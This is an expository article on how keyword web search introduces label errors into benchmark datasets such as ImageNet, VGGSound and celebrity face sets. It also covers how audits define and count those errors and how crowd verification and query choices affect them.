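# Label errors in web-harvested benchmark datasets: how keyword search produces them and how audits find them

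## What a web-harvested benchmark is and what counts as a label error

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a label that serves as its correct answer. The label is a class name from a closed list, such as "pier" or "computer mouse" for a photograph, or "shaking hands" for a video clip. To score a model, researchers run it on every item and calculate its accuracy, the share of its answers that match the labels. This is called top-1 accuracy if only the model's first guess counts. Nobody checks the labels during scoring, so a model that correctly identifies a suspension bridge is marked wrong if the label is "pier", and a model that answers "pier" is marked right.

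Researchers have long known about mistakes in training data, but mistakes in test data got less attention. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observed that people often assume test labels are correct if the test set comes from the same source as the training set. They called this a fallacy. A collection process that mislabels training items will mislabel test items too.

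A web-harvested benchmark is a test set built by searching the web for the names of its classes. Each item's label starts out as the search term that returned it, before anyone has looked at the item.

### From class name to test item

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) divides building such a dataset into three steps: defining the classes, collecting images that might show them, and checking those images. A query is the search term, usually a class name, alone or with added words. A candidate is any unchecked item that a query returns. Verification is the check, by people or by a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes), that decides which candidates enter the dataset.

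ImageNet, the best-known case, took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms into sets called synsets, one per concept. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, used the synonyms in each synset as queries on several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added queries. For "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each candidate image contained the class.

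Most candidate images did not show the intended class. Deng and colleagues put query precision, the share of candidates that do, at around 10% for image search at the time. They gathered over 10,000 candidates per synset on average, which at that rate gives about 1,000 correct images, the top of their target range.

When query precision is this low, the accuracy of the labels depends almost entirely on verification. Suppose the checkers accept every good candidate and wrongly accept one bad candidate in a hundred. From 1,000 good and 9,000 bad candidates, they would accept 90 bad ones, so 8% of the finished class would be mislabeled. If query precision were 50%, the same checkers would leave only 1% mislabeled.

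The full ImageNet holds 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets. The benchmark is ImageNet-1k, a 1,000-class subset made for an annual competition and described by Russakovsky and colleagues. The organisers withheld the labels of the competition's test images, so researchers normally test on the 50,000 validation images, 50 per class.

80 Million Tiny Images, an older collection, was built without the third step. Its builders queried search engines with WordNet nouns and kept the results as 32 by 32 pixel images. Each image's label is the search keyword that found it, as Krizhevsky (2010) explains in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*. Deng and colleagues estimated that perhaps 10 to 25% of the images were clean. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of Tiny Images with new labels, in ten classes that its makers designed not to overlap. For example, pickup trucks appear under neither "automobile"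 nor "truck".

Three large video sets follow the same plan, with different checks:

- Kinetics covers human actions. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, matched action names against the titles of YouTube videos and had people confirm the clips.
- YouTube-8M sits at the edge of the definition. Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues (2016), in *YouTube-8M*, took both videos and labels from YouTube's own annotation system, which infers topics from signals such as metadata and clicks on search results.
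- VGGSound covers sounds together with their visible sources. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *VGG-Sound*, searched YouTube for the class names and left most of the checking to classifiers.

| Benchmark | Contents | Query | Verification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 classes; 50,000 validation images | WordNet synonyms, in several languages | Workers vote on each image | Russakovsky and colleagues |
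| 80 Million Tiny Images | Tiny pictures, one class per noun | The noun | None | Krizhevsky |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 images in 10 classes, 10,000 of them for testing | As for Tiny Images | New labels, independent of the keyword | Krizhevsky |
| Kinetics | 306,245 clips of about 10 seconds, 400 actions | Action name against video title | At least three of five workers confirm each clip | Kay and colleagues |
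| YouTube-8M | 8.3 million videos, 4,800 topics | Topic in YouTube's annotation system | Raters judge the topics, not each video | Abu-El-Haija and colleagues |
| VGGSound | About 200,000 clips of 10 seconds, 309 sounds | Class name, with variants and translations | Image and sound classifiers; people check 20 clips per class | Chen and colleagues |

### Kinds of label defect

Each image has a benchmark label, *g*, and a set, *L*, of all the listed classes that a careful observer would find in it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) sorts ImageNet images by how *g* and *L* relate, and most of the defects below can be described by that relation.

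A label is wrong when it names something that is not in the item, so *L* contains at least one class but not *g*. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an image labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, an error anyone can see. They also found an image labelled "Saharan horned viper" that showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. They confirmed the error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

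With a missing label, *g* is correct but *L* also contains other classes. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, all of them ImageNet classes. Kay and colleagues mention a Kinetics clip of somebody texting while driving a car. Both "texting" and "driving a car" are Kinetics classes, but the clip probably appears under only one. The checkers made no mistake in these cases, because the format allows only one label per item. According to Volkov and colleagues, the query typically determines which label an ImageNet item gets. That label need not name the most prominent object. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi, 2023) shows an ImageNet picture labeled "oboe" in which people see an orchestra.

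Some items fit no class, so *L* is empty. One example would be a photograph with a finger over the lens, which Northcutt and colleagues mention. Relabeling cannot fix such items, and auditors disagree about how to score them. Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct, while Volkov and colleagues exclude the image.

Overlapping classes are a fault in the class list rather than in any one item. ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook computer", and VGGSound has both "timpani" and "tympani". Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the ImageNet hierarchy, which excludes pairs like "dog" and "whippet". This rule still allows "sports car" and "convertible", and Giunchiglia and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which of the two fit the same picture. For true synonyms, the usual remedy is a list of equivalent pairs,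 so that if one name in a pair is in *L*, the scorer also accepts the other.

Video adds its own defect, a label that is true of the sound but not of the picture. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *VGGSounder*, report VGGSound clips in which crickets chirp but none are visible, and they point out that a camera cannot show "wind noise". Such a label is a correct answer for a model given the audio, but it may be impossible to infer from the frames alone. To record this, an auditor needs to replace *L* with two sets, one for what is audible and one for what is visible.

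### How the definition decides the error rate

An audit is a later examination of a dataset to find or count its label errors. The error rate it reports depends heavily on which of these defects the auditors count. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet-1k validation set, meaning they assigned labels again by a stated procedure, and their counts support at least four defensible error rates.

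| What counts as an error | Images | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The image fits no class | 1,886 | 3.8% |
| The label is wrong and some other class is right | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| Either of these | 6,036 | 12.1% |
| Either of these, or the label is right but others are missing | 21,315 | 42.6% |

Volkov and colleagues use the third definition when they call about 12% of the labels incorrect. The fourth definition is the least stable because the number of missing labels depends on how hard people look. The team first told annotators to mark every visible object, but changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing after annotators ended up zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The finished labels still put more than one class in 33.3% of the images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. Volkov and colleagues attribute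 the difference to having started by labelling every visible object.

The often-quoted 6% figure for ImageNet, from Northcutt and colleagues, also combines different kinds of cases. It counts 2,916 images for which fewer than three of five workers chose the original label alone. For 597 of them, a majority saw both the original class and another one, so the label is incomplete rather than wrong. For another 598, the workers reached no majority. For the remaining 1,721 images, or 3.4%, most workers agreed that the original class was absent.

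Whether a label counts as an error can depend on whose rules are applied. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite a guitar-shaped birthday cake labeled "acoustic guitar" as a simple case of annotator carelessness. The label would probably be correct under the rules of Volkov and colleagues, where a toy, drawing or other artificial likeness still belongs to the class but is tagged as a "rendition".

The gap between definitions can be even wider in video. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues had raters exhaustively label over 8,000 YouTube-8M test videos. Of the dataset's labels for these videos, 78.8% were right, but the dataset contained only 14.5% of the labels that the raters thought applied. Part of that shortfall is deliberate, because YouTube-8M is meant to record only a video's main topics, such as "mountain biking", and not also dirt, road, person and sky. Whether a missing "road" label counts as an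 error depends on what the benchmark is for.

*ACAV100M* (2021) describes a study in which people watched 100 random VGGSound clips and judged whether sound and picture corresponded. By majority vote, 84% did. Zverev and colleagues had annotators mark whether each label was audible and whether it was visible, and found a mismatch in 48.43% of the test clips. The two studies used different samples, but the different questions probably explain much of the gap. A viewer may judge that a clip's sound and picture correspond even if the source of one sound is never visible.

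### Random slips and systematic errors

Two benchmarks can have the same error rate but very different problems. A test set laid out like ImageNet-1k's, with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, has an overall error rate of 0.1% if 50 labels are wrong, regardless of which classes those errors are in.

If the label errors are random and no class has more than one, a perfect model scores 98% on each of the 50 affected classes and 100% on the rest, and hardly anyone would mind the difference.

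If all 50 wrong labels are instead in one class, because the query had a second meaning and the search engine returned pictures of the wrong thing, the perfect model scores zero on that class. A model that learned the class from training images found with the same query could score 100%. The perfect model's overall accuracy is still 99.9% in both cases, and an auditor who draws 1,000 images at random should expect to find one wrong label in both. Errors of the second kind are systematic, meaning that the wrong label recurs for the same reason across many items in a class.

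Majority voting reduces random mistakes but does little to reduce systematic ones. If each of five checkers errs independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five misunderstand the class name in the same way, their vote is no more accurate than one checker's judgment. Volkov and colleagues also argue that majority voting among crowd workers reduces random errors but leaves shared biases in place.

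Automatic cleaning can fail in a similar way. Chen and colleagues state that one stage of VGGSound's construction assumes "no systematic bias in the noisy samples", meaning that the wrong clips in a class do not all come from the same other category. They split the clips of each class into halves, trained sound classifiers on one half to predict the labels of the other, and at first kept the clips whose label was among the top three predictions. This tends to remove scattered mistakes, because a classifier can learn little from them. But if a fifth of the clips in a class had the same wrong sound, the classifier could learn that sound as part of the class, and those clips could be kept.

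How far real label errors are systematic depends somewhat on what "systematic" means. Northcutt and colleagues conclude from their human checks that the errors in common benchmarks are primarily systematic. They mean that some classes are more likely to be confused than others. For example, a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player". This is good evidence that the errors don't come from carelessness alone, but it doesn't show that a search query caused the errors in a class. Showing that requires examining the class as a whole.

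### Detector recall

Checking every item by hand is slow, so many audits begin with an automated tool, or detector, that flags items whose labels may be wrong. The precision of the flags is the share that mark labels that are actually wrong. Detector recall is the share of all wrong labels in the set that the tool flags.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that AI judges found label errors with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68. The test used ImageNet images selected by filters for difficult cases, with the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues as the reference. For every 100 wrong labels, the judges caught 68, missed 32 and wrongly flagged about 11 correct labels.

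Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires checking the items a tool flagged. Measuring recall also requires examining items the tool passed over. Northcutt and colleagues had workers review all 5,440 ImageNet images that their tool flagged, and the workers confirmed 54% of the flags. The workers did not review the other 44,560 images, so the 6% error rate is a lower bound on errors as the researchers defined them.

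## How a search term brings in the wrong images

Every wrong label in a benchmark like ImageNet began as a bad search result that the checkers missed. The bad results for a class tend to share a few causes, most of which come from how image search works.

### How an image search matches words to pictures

An image search engine identifies what a picture shows largely from the text around it. Google (2012) told website owners that its software looks at the text and title of the page where it found an image, the image's file name, the text of links pointing to it, and its alt text, a short description the page's author can add for people who cannot see the image. Google said the software might also analyse the picture itself. It lists much the same signals in its current documentation, where it says the file name gives only "very light clues".

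In *Semantic Image Search for Robotic Applications*, Kulvicius, Markelic and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why matching a search term to the text near an image can bring in the wrong images. One word can name several things, as "jaguar" names an animal and a car. The text also may not describe the image, because people who make web pages don't always name their pictures after what is in them.

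Schroff, Criminisi and Zisserman (2007, extended 2011), in *Harvesting Image Databases from the Web*, measured how well the surrounding text predicts what a picture shows. They downloaded images for 18 simple classes, such as "airplane", "camel", "shark" and "wristwatch", and marked each image by hand as showing the class or not. For every image they also recorded whether the query word appeared in each of seven places:

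- the file name
- the file's directory
- the alt text
- the image's title
- the title of the page
- the ten words on either side of the image
- the words 11 to 50 places away

The images in each class were ranked by how likely they were to be correct given their pattern of matches, as estimated from the other 17 classes. On average, about 40% of the top 100 images were still wrong. In the unranked pool, about 65% were wrong, even after a filter had removed many drawings, maps and charts.

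The ranking worked well for "wristwatch" and "giraffe", where the wrong images near the top of the lists were mostly unrelated to each other. It worked badly for "airplane", "beaver", "camel" and "tiger", where the wrong images were related. The "airplane" list contained airplane food, airports, toy airplanes, paper airplanes and cabin interiors. Text matching can't remove these images because they all appear near the word "airplane" on web pages.

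Schroff and colleagues then trained an image classifier on the top-ranked pictures of each class, hoping it would learn the class and push the remaining errors down the list. This helped for most classes. Where the text ranking was poor, however, the classifier sometimes did worse than one trained on a random sample of the same downloads. The researchers attribute this to bad text rankings, which can supply pictures that look alike but show the wrong thing. The classifier then learns the wrong thing, and the systematic error gets through the automatic cleaning step.

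### How often the results are right

The precision of Google Image Search averaged 39% over the 18 classes and was as low as 32% for "shark". The lower figure is sometimes quoted as if it were the average. For example, *A Latent Model for Visual Disambiguation of Keyword-based Image Search* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2009) gives 32% as the precision of Google Image Search without saying that the figure is for "shark".

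Precision fell to 29% when Schroff and colleagues added pictures from the pages that an ordinary web search returned. When they instead downloaded the other pictures on the page behind each Google image result, only about 4% of the images were correct. They think this is because many results come from gallery pages with pictures of all sorts, from which Google had already picked the relevant one. A collector who needs thousands of images per class has to go further than the first page of results, and precision probably falls then too.

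The 10% figure that ImageNet's builders gave for image search is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues took it from the paper that introduced 80 Million Tiny Images, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) repeated it ten years later. But *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2020) cites the same Tiny Images paper for a figure of about 44% correct labels. The two numbers may come from different stages of collection or different standards for counting an image as correct. Either way, 10% is a rough, second-hand figure and not a measurement of ImageNet's own candidate images.

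Yilmaz and Heckel also collected new candidates by searching users' photo tags on Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes and downloading 1.45 million images. From manual inspections, they estimated that 10% to 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class. They chose Flickr because Google's results change over time and already depend on models trained with human labels. They avoided classes whose names or search results overlapped much, so the share of correct labels could well be lower across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

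More recent search engines have not solved the problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition*, built two training sets, Web-COCO and Web-Pascal, by searching Google, Baidu and Bing for everyday categories, alone or in combinations such as "person, car, bus". They kept 290,000 images and annotated a random 20,000 by hand. Compared with these annotations, the search keywords had an average precision of 46.1% and an average recall of 64.6%, so more than half of the labels were wrong for a typical category, and the keywords missed about a third of the objects that were there. The 46.1% is not directly comparable with the 39% for Google in the earlier study, because searching for three things at once is a harder test than searching for one: an engine may return a picture of a person and a car with no bus.

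The highest figure, 68% correct, comes from *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Three to five workers checked each of 212,588 images from Google and rejected 67,029. The team took only the top results and added a broader category to each class name. For some of the images, it searched with a picture instead of words. The workers answered a yes-or-no question, and people sometimes accept wrong images in that format, so the true share of correct images may be somewhat lower.

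| What the collectors searched | Share of labels correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google Image Search, 18 classes | 39% on average, 32% for "shark" | Schroff and colleagues |
| Google web and image search combined, same classes | 29% | Schroff and colleagues |
| Several search engines, for Tiny Images | About 44% | Yilmaz and Heckel |
| Flickr tags, 100 ImageNet classes | 10% to 50%, depending on class | Yilmaz and Heckel |
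| Google, top results for 296 classes | 68% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Google, Baidu and Bing, combinations of 80 categories | 46.1% | Xu and colleagues |

### Words with several uses

Most obviously, a query can fail because the word has two dictionary meanings. WordNet has separate "crane" synsets for the bird and the machine, and both are ImageNet classes (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). A search for "crane" alone is likely to return images of both, so some of the candidates for each class belong to the other. Video searches have the same problem with action names such as "skipping", which can mean a way of moving or a game with a rope.

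A synonym with a second meaning can also bring in the wrong images. ImageNet's builders used every word in a synset as a query, and one synset reads "diaper, nappy, napkin". Kisel and colleagues note that "napkin" is not really a synonym of the other two. The builders would have searched for it anyway and presumably received pictures of table napkins.

Each ImageNet class is a synset with one definition, which the workers saw when they voted. Deng and colleagues were referring to this when they wrote that ImageNet avoids such confusion "by construction". But the search engine received only the words, so any sorting of the two meanings had to happen later, when people looked at the candidate images.

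In the 18 classes that Schroff and colleagues studied, some wrong images came from products and teams named after the search word. A search for "shark" returned the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, and "camel" returned cigarettes. Other results used the word to describe something else, as "tiger" does in "tiger shark". Multiple dictionary meanings were a small part of the problem. Most of the words don't have two distinct meanings as "bank" does, so a collector could not have predicted the bad results by looking them up.

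Wan and colleagues picked ten common uses of the word "tiger" from Wikipedia, and only two of them, the Bengal tiger and the white tiger, are real tigers. The rest include a golfer, a beer, a tank, a snake, a baseball team and a version of Apple's operating system. All of these can be correct results for the query. They are wrong only because the collector wanted the animal, which the search term alone doesn't specify.

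The pictures of airplane food and airports are a different kind of error, because the search term has its intended meaning. The page is about airplanes, but the picture shows something associated with them. These errors are hard to prevent by choosing a less ambiguous term, because "airplane" is already about as clear as a class name can be.

### Names that do not match their definitions

The usual meaning of some ImageNet class names differs from the WordNet definition. Kisel and colleagues give the example of "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a convex lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire. The images in the class show sunglasses. ImageNet also has a class called "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades", so the benchmark has two classes for sunglasses and none for the lens. An auditor would accept the images in "sunglass" if they went by the name but reject them if they went by the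 definition.

"Tiger cat" is a more complicated case. WordNet defines the ImageNet class as "a cat having a striped coat", meaning a domestic cat. Kisel and colleagues found four kinds of picture in it:

- Some show a striped domestic cat, as the definition requires.
- Some show a domestic cat whose coat is not clearly visible. These might belong to another ImageNet class, "tabby", which WordNet defines as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". Some dictionaries count stripes as a kind of mottling, and most treat every tiger cat as a tabby, so the two classes overlap even when the coat is in full view.
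- Some show a small wild cat of the genus *Leopardus*, such as an ocelot, a margay or an oncilla. WordNet has a separate synset for these, also named "tiger cat", which covers medium-sized striped wildcats of Central and South America. According to Kisel and colleagues, this is the more common use of the phrase in everyday language.
- Some show tigers, which have their own ImageNet class.

A single query returned images matching a second dictionary meaning of the phrase, images matching a near-synonym, and images of tigers, whose name is part of the phrase. The tigers are the strangest of these, because workers accepted them even though nobody needs special knowledge to tell a tiger from a house cat.

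To estimate how common each kind is, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a publicly available vision-language model, on the training images of the three classes and recorded which ImageNet class name it assigned to each image.

| ImageNet label | Model chose "tiger" | Model chose "tabby" | Model chose "tiger cat" | Model chose another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
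| Tabby | 0% | 76.4% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Tiger | 99.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% |

The model classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" images as tigers. At ImageNet's average of 1,281 training images per class, that would be about 300 pictures. Kisel and colleagues trust this as an estimate of how many tigers the class contains, though they warn that any disagreement between model and label can be the model's mistake. The other results in the table support the estimate. The model classified none of the tabbies as tigers and got almost every picture in the "tiger" class right, so it rarely confuses tigers with house cats. It may still have misclassified some of the wild cats as tigers, and only a count by hand would settle the number.

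The 6.9% in the "tiger cat" column is much less reliable. Many of the same cats could be called either "tiger cat" or "tabby", and the model, which can assign only one name, usually assigns "tabby", so the figure doesn't mean that 93% of the labels are wrong.

The class names "laptop" and "notebook computer" mean nearly the same thing. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook computer as a small compact portable computer. If there was once a difference in size and weight, it has mostly disappeared from everyday speech. OpenCLIP classified 44.6% of the "laptop" images as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops. It classified 65.8% of the "notebook" images as notebooks and 17.2% as laptops. When two queries return the same kind of picture, the label mostly records which search found it. A better search would not help, because the results are correct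 for both names. Kisel and colleagues see no remedy except to merge the two classes or stop penalising models for confusing them.

### Personal names

Each class in a face recognition dataset is a person, and most builders of these datasets searched for celebrities by name. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that, on average, only about 40% of the first 200 photos for a name were usable. They call this recall, but it appears to be query precision, the share of returned photos that show the right person. They also sampled images from several existing datasets, sorted the labels into correct, doubtful and wrong, and found that datasets with more than a million images typically had over 30% noise.

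Some errors come from ambiguous names. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) examined LFW and CelebA, two widely used sets of celebrity photographs. They found the actresses Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones under the single name "Zoe Lister". One identity was a fictional character, and another was the band All That Remains, with a photo of one man. Different spellings also split some people into two identities. This happened almost only with non-Western names, so an error rate for the whole dataset would not show which names were affected.

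Other errors occur when people are photographed together. Zhang, Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *A Method for Curation of Web-Scraped Face Image Datasets*, examined the Asian Face Dataset, where the folder for the table tennis player Ma Long contains pictures of his teammate Zhang Jike. The folder for the figure skater Shen Xue contains only pictures of her skating partner, Zhao Hongbo. The search may have correctly returned photos of Shen, since the pair are always photographed together. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the face detector, which crops one face from each photo, repeatedly selected Zhao's because it was bigger.

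Not every collector tried to remove such errors. *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016) uses about 100 search results for each celebrity and leaves the noise in. One of its example images for Steve Jobs blends his face with that of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that a bad search produces. In a label flip, the picture shows another person who is also in the dataset, such as Zhang Jike in Ma Long's folder. An outlier shows a person or thing that belongs to none of the classes. They added increasing amounts of each kind of error to their own cleaned dataset and trained models on it. Both kinds reduced accuracy, but label flips reduced it more.

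### How web noise differs from random noise

Researchers often study label errors by taking a clean dataset and changing a chosen share of its labels to other classes at random. Jiang and colleagues tested whether these artificial errors are a good substitute for the ones a web search produces.

"Beyond Synthetic Noise: Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels" started with two clean training sets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 everyday classes, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. In one version, it flipped labels at random. In the other, it kept the labels but replaced some of the pictures with wrong ones that Google had returned for the same class. It made both versions at ten noise levels, from 0% to 80%, trained networks on each and tested them on the same clean images.

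The web errors differed from the random ones in three ways. The wrong pictures looked more like correct ones than randomly mislabeled pictures did, and they could show anything, including things outside the dataset's list of classes. Whether a web label was wrong also depended on what the picture showed, while random flips happen regardless of the picture's content.

The web errors reduced the networks' accuracy much less. The table gives the best accuracy from ordinary training, averaged over the ten noise levels. Fine-tuning means starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

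| Training set | Random flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong picture from the web still teaches the network something because it is related to the class. A picture of a similar car, for example, is less misleading than a picture of a random one. But the type of error could also explain the difference. Their random errors were all label flips, while their web errors came largely from outside the class list, and Wang and colleagues had already found flips to be more harmful than such outliers. The experiment does not separate the two effects. It also spread the errors evenly over the classes, whereas real query failures are concentrated in classes like "tiger cat".

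The web errors were also harder to correct for. The team's training method gives more weight to examples that seem clean and blends pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet at the 50% noise level, it improved accuracy by 16.3% with randomly flipped labels but by only 2.4% with web errors. Some of that gap is expected because the web errors had done less damage before the method was applied.

When labels are flipped at random, a network first learns the general pattern of each class and only later memorises the wrong labels. Its accuracy on clean images therefore rises and then drops, and stopping training at the peak, known as early stopping, avoids much of the harm. With web errors, Jiang and colleagues found that the drop was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it almost vanished. They concluded that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web. If so, cleaning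 methods that detect wrong labels by how slowly a model learns them would work less well on web-harvested datasets.

Yilmaz and Heckel agree that real errors are more structured than random ones and do less harm, but early stopping worked well for them. A network trained on their uncleaned Flickr images and stopped early had an error rate of 10.56% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 15% for the same network trained on ImageNet's clean images. However, they had about eleven times as many images and left out classes with overlapping names. When they included such classes, error rates were high. The two results are compatible if early stopping limits the effect of unrelated images but fails for errors that resemble the class, which are the errors that ambiguous or overlapping names produce.

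All of these experiments are about training, where a network can average over many examples. A test set offers no such protection.

### What collectors can do at the query

The simplest remedy is to add a word for the broader category. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) describes this as a full solution. In its examples, a search for "jay" may not return birds but "jay bird" will, and "boxer dog", "crane bird" and "crane lift" resolve the ambiguity in the other names. This probably works for many words with two dictionary meanings. It cannot do much for "tiger cat", because the name already includes the broader word and tigers and ocelots are cats too. Jiang and colleagues added the broader category to all their text queries but still had to reject almost a third of the images they collected.

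ImageNet's builders also added such words, but to get more images. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the builders added a parent word only if it appeared in the WordNet definition. They also kept the original query, so they combined the results for "whippet dog" with those for "whippet". For an ambiguous name, this lowers the proportion of wrong images but doesn't remove them.

Dataset builders also translated search terms to get more images, and more varied ones. Translation can separate two meanings of a word when the other language has a word for each. For "crane", Spanish has *grulla* for the bird and *grúa* for the machine, but Italian uses *gru* for both. Brand names often stay the same across languages, and a translated query for "airplane" can still return images of airplane food.

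Collectors can also search for more specific phrases. *Learning Deep Visual Object Models From Noisy Web Data* (2017) describes taking phrases from tools that website owners use to attract search traffic, then submitting them to three search engines. This method produces many queries that people actually type, but a popular phrase can be as ambiguous as the original word. Wan and colleagues found that searching for "mouse computing" gave more uniform results than "mouse", but the results still included several meanings.

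Kulvicius and colleagues added a check to this approach. They searched for "coffee cup", "tea cup", "full cup" and plain "cup", and kept a picture only if similar ones turned up in several of the searches. They reasoned that pictures of an unintended meaning were unlikely to turn up for every phrase. Five people judged the results, and the method beat an ordinary Google search on "cup", "glass" and "apple" but not on "milk", perhaps because milk takes the shape of its container and the judges often disagreed about what counted. The researchers had to choose the extra words by hand, which would be a lot of work for 1,000 classes. The method also favours pictures that resemble each other, so it may throw out correct but unusual ones.

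Another option is to accept the ambiguous results and sort them by meaning afterwards. Wan and colleagues did this for ten words, including "bass", "mouse" and "tiger", which have 62 meanings between them. They searched for each meaning separately, used the results to model what it looks like, and then re-ranked the pictures for the original word. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a picture with the wanted meaning ranks above one without it. A random order scores 0.5 on average. Averaged over the 62 meanings, Google's order scored 0.45, a classifier trained on the separate searches 0.73, and their full method 0.78.

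That is a large improvement, but the team had to pick up to ten meanings per word by hand because Wikipedia listed many trivial ones. Images also don't fall into groups that match dictionary meanings. One group of results for "apple" consisted of drawings, which could easily include both the fruit and the company's logo. Sorting by meaning doesn't help with "laptop" and "notebook" either, because their meanings are the same.

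Instead of changing the query, Wang and colleagues took their celebrity photos from IMDb, a film database with a separate page for each person. The share of usable photos rose from about 40% to about 90%. Each page identifies which Zoe is meant, but a still from a film often shows several actors. Fifty annotators therefore still had to find the right face in each picture, and they spent a month reducing two million images to 1.7 million.

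## Checking candidates with a yes-or-no question

Most of the images that a search returns for a class like "shark" or "airplane" show something else. To filter them out, ImageNet's builders paid online workers to say whether each image contained the object. This question is quick to answer and works for any class. Its weakness is that workers can answer it without knowing what else the image might show.

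### What the workers saw

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the original page, because the team copied the procedure closely to make a new test set. The page showed a worker a grid of 48 candidates for one class, with the class's WordNet definition and a link to a Wikipedia article, and the worker selected the images that contained the object. Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures, so they encouraged workers to accept an object even if something partly hid it or the scene was cluttered. The instructions ruled out drawings and paintings.

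The query had already fixed the label, so a worker who noticed a tiger among the candidates for "tiger cat" could leave it unselected but couldn't move it to "tiger". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers also had no list of the other classes. A worker looking at a grid for one breed of terrier had no way of knowing that the dataset contained 23 others, or which details separated them.

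About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years, according to Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*.

### How many votes an image needed

Workers often disagreed. Deng and colleagues give an example in which six randomly chosen workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, but they split four to two on another and three to three on the last. Workers disagreed much less about "cat", so a fixed number of votes would have been too many for easy classes or too few for hard ones.

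The team therefore set the number separately for each class:

1. At least ten workers voted on each image in a random sample of the candidates.
2. From these votes, the team estimated how likely an image was to be good after any given combination of yes and no votes.
3. For each remaining candidate, the team kept collecting votes until this estimate reached a preset threshold.

The estimates for the two cat classes were as follows.

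| Votes so far | Chance that a "cat" image is good | Chance that a "Burmese cat" image is good |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| One yes, one no | 46% | 49% |
| One no | 7% | 23% |
| Two no | 2% | 12% |

A second yes vote multiplies the odds that a "cat" image is good by nearly six, but it only slightly more than doubles them for "Burmese cat". At a 95% threshold, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat". The real thresholds are unknown. Recht and colleagues wanted to reuse them but found that the ImageNet papers don't give them. They say that *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012), the doctoral thesis of the original paper's first author, Deng, describes the algorithm clearly but not in enough detail to run it again.

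The method adapts well to classes that people know are hard, but it is less clear whether it can detect classes that people find easy and get wrong. Deng and colleagues do not explain how they decided which images in the first sample were good. If they used the consensus of the ten or more workers, which seems likely, the table measures how well a few workers predict the opinion of ten. If all ten accepted tigers as tiger cats, the estimates would then show high confidence after very few votes, and the class would get less checking than "Burmese cat".

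### The builders' own accuracy figures

Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of ImageNet's labels were correct. To measure this, they drew 80 synsets at random from all levels of the mammal and vehicle parts of the hierarchy and had an independent group check every image. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set themselves and found five errors, which also gives 99.7%.

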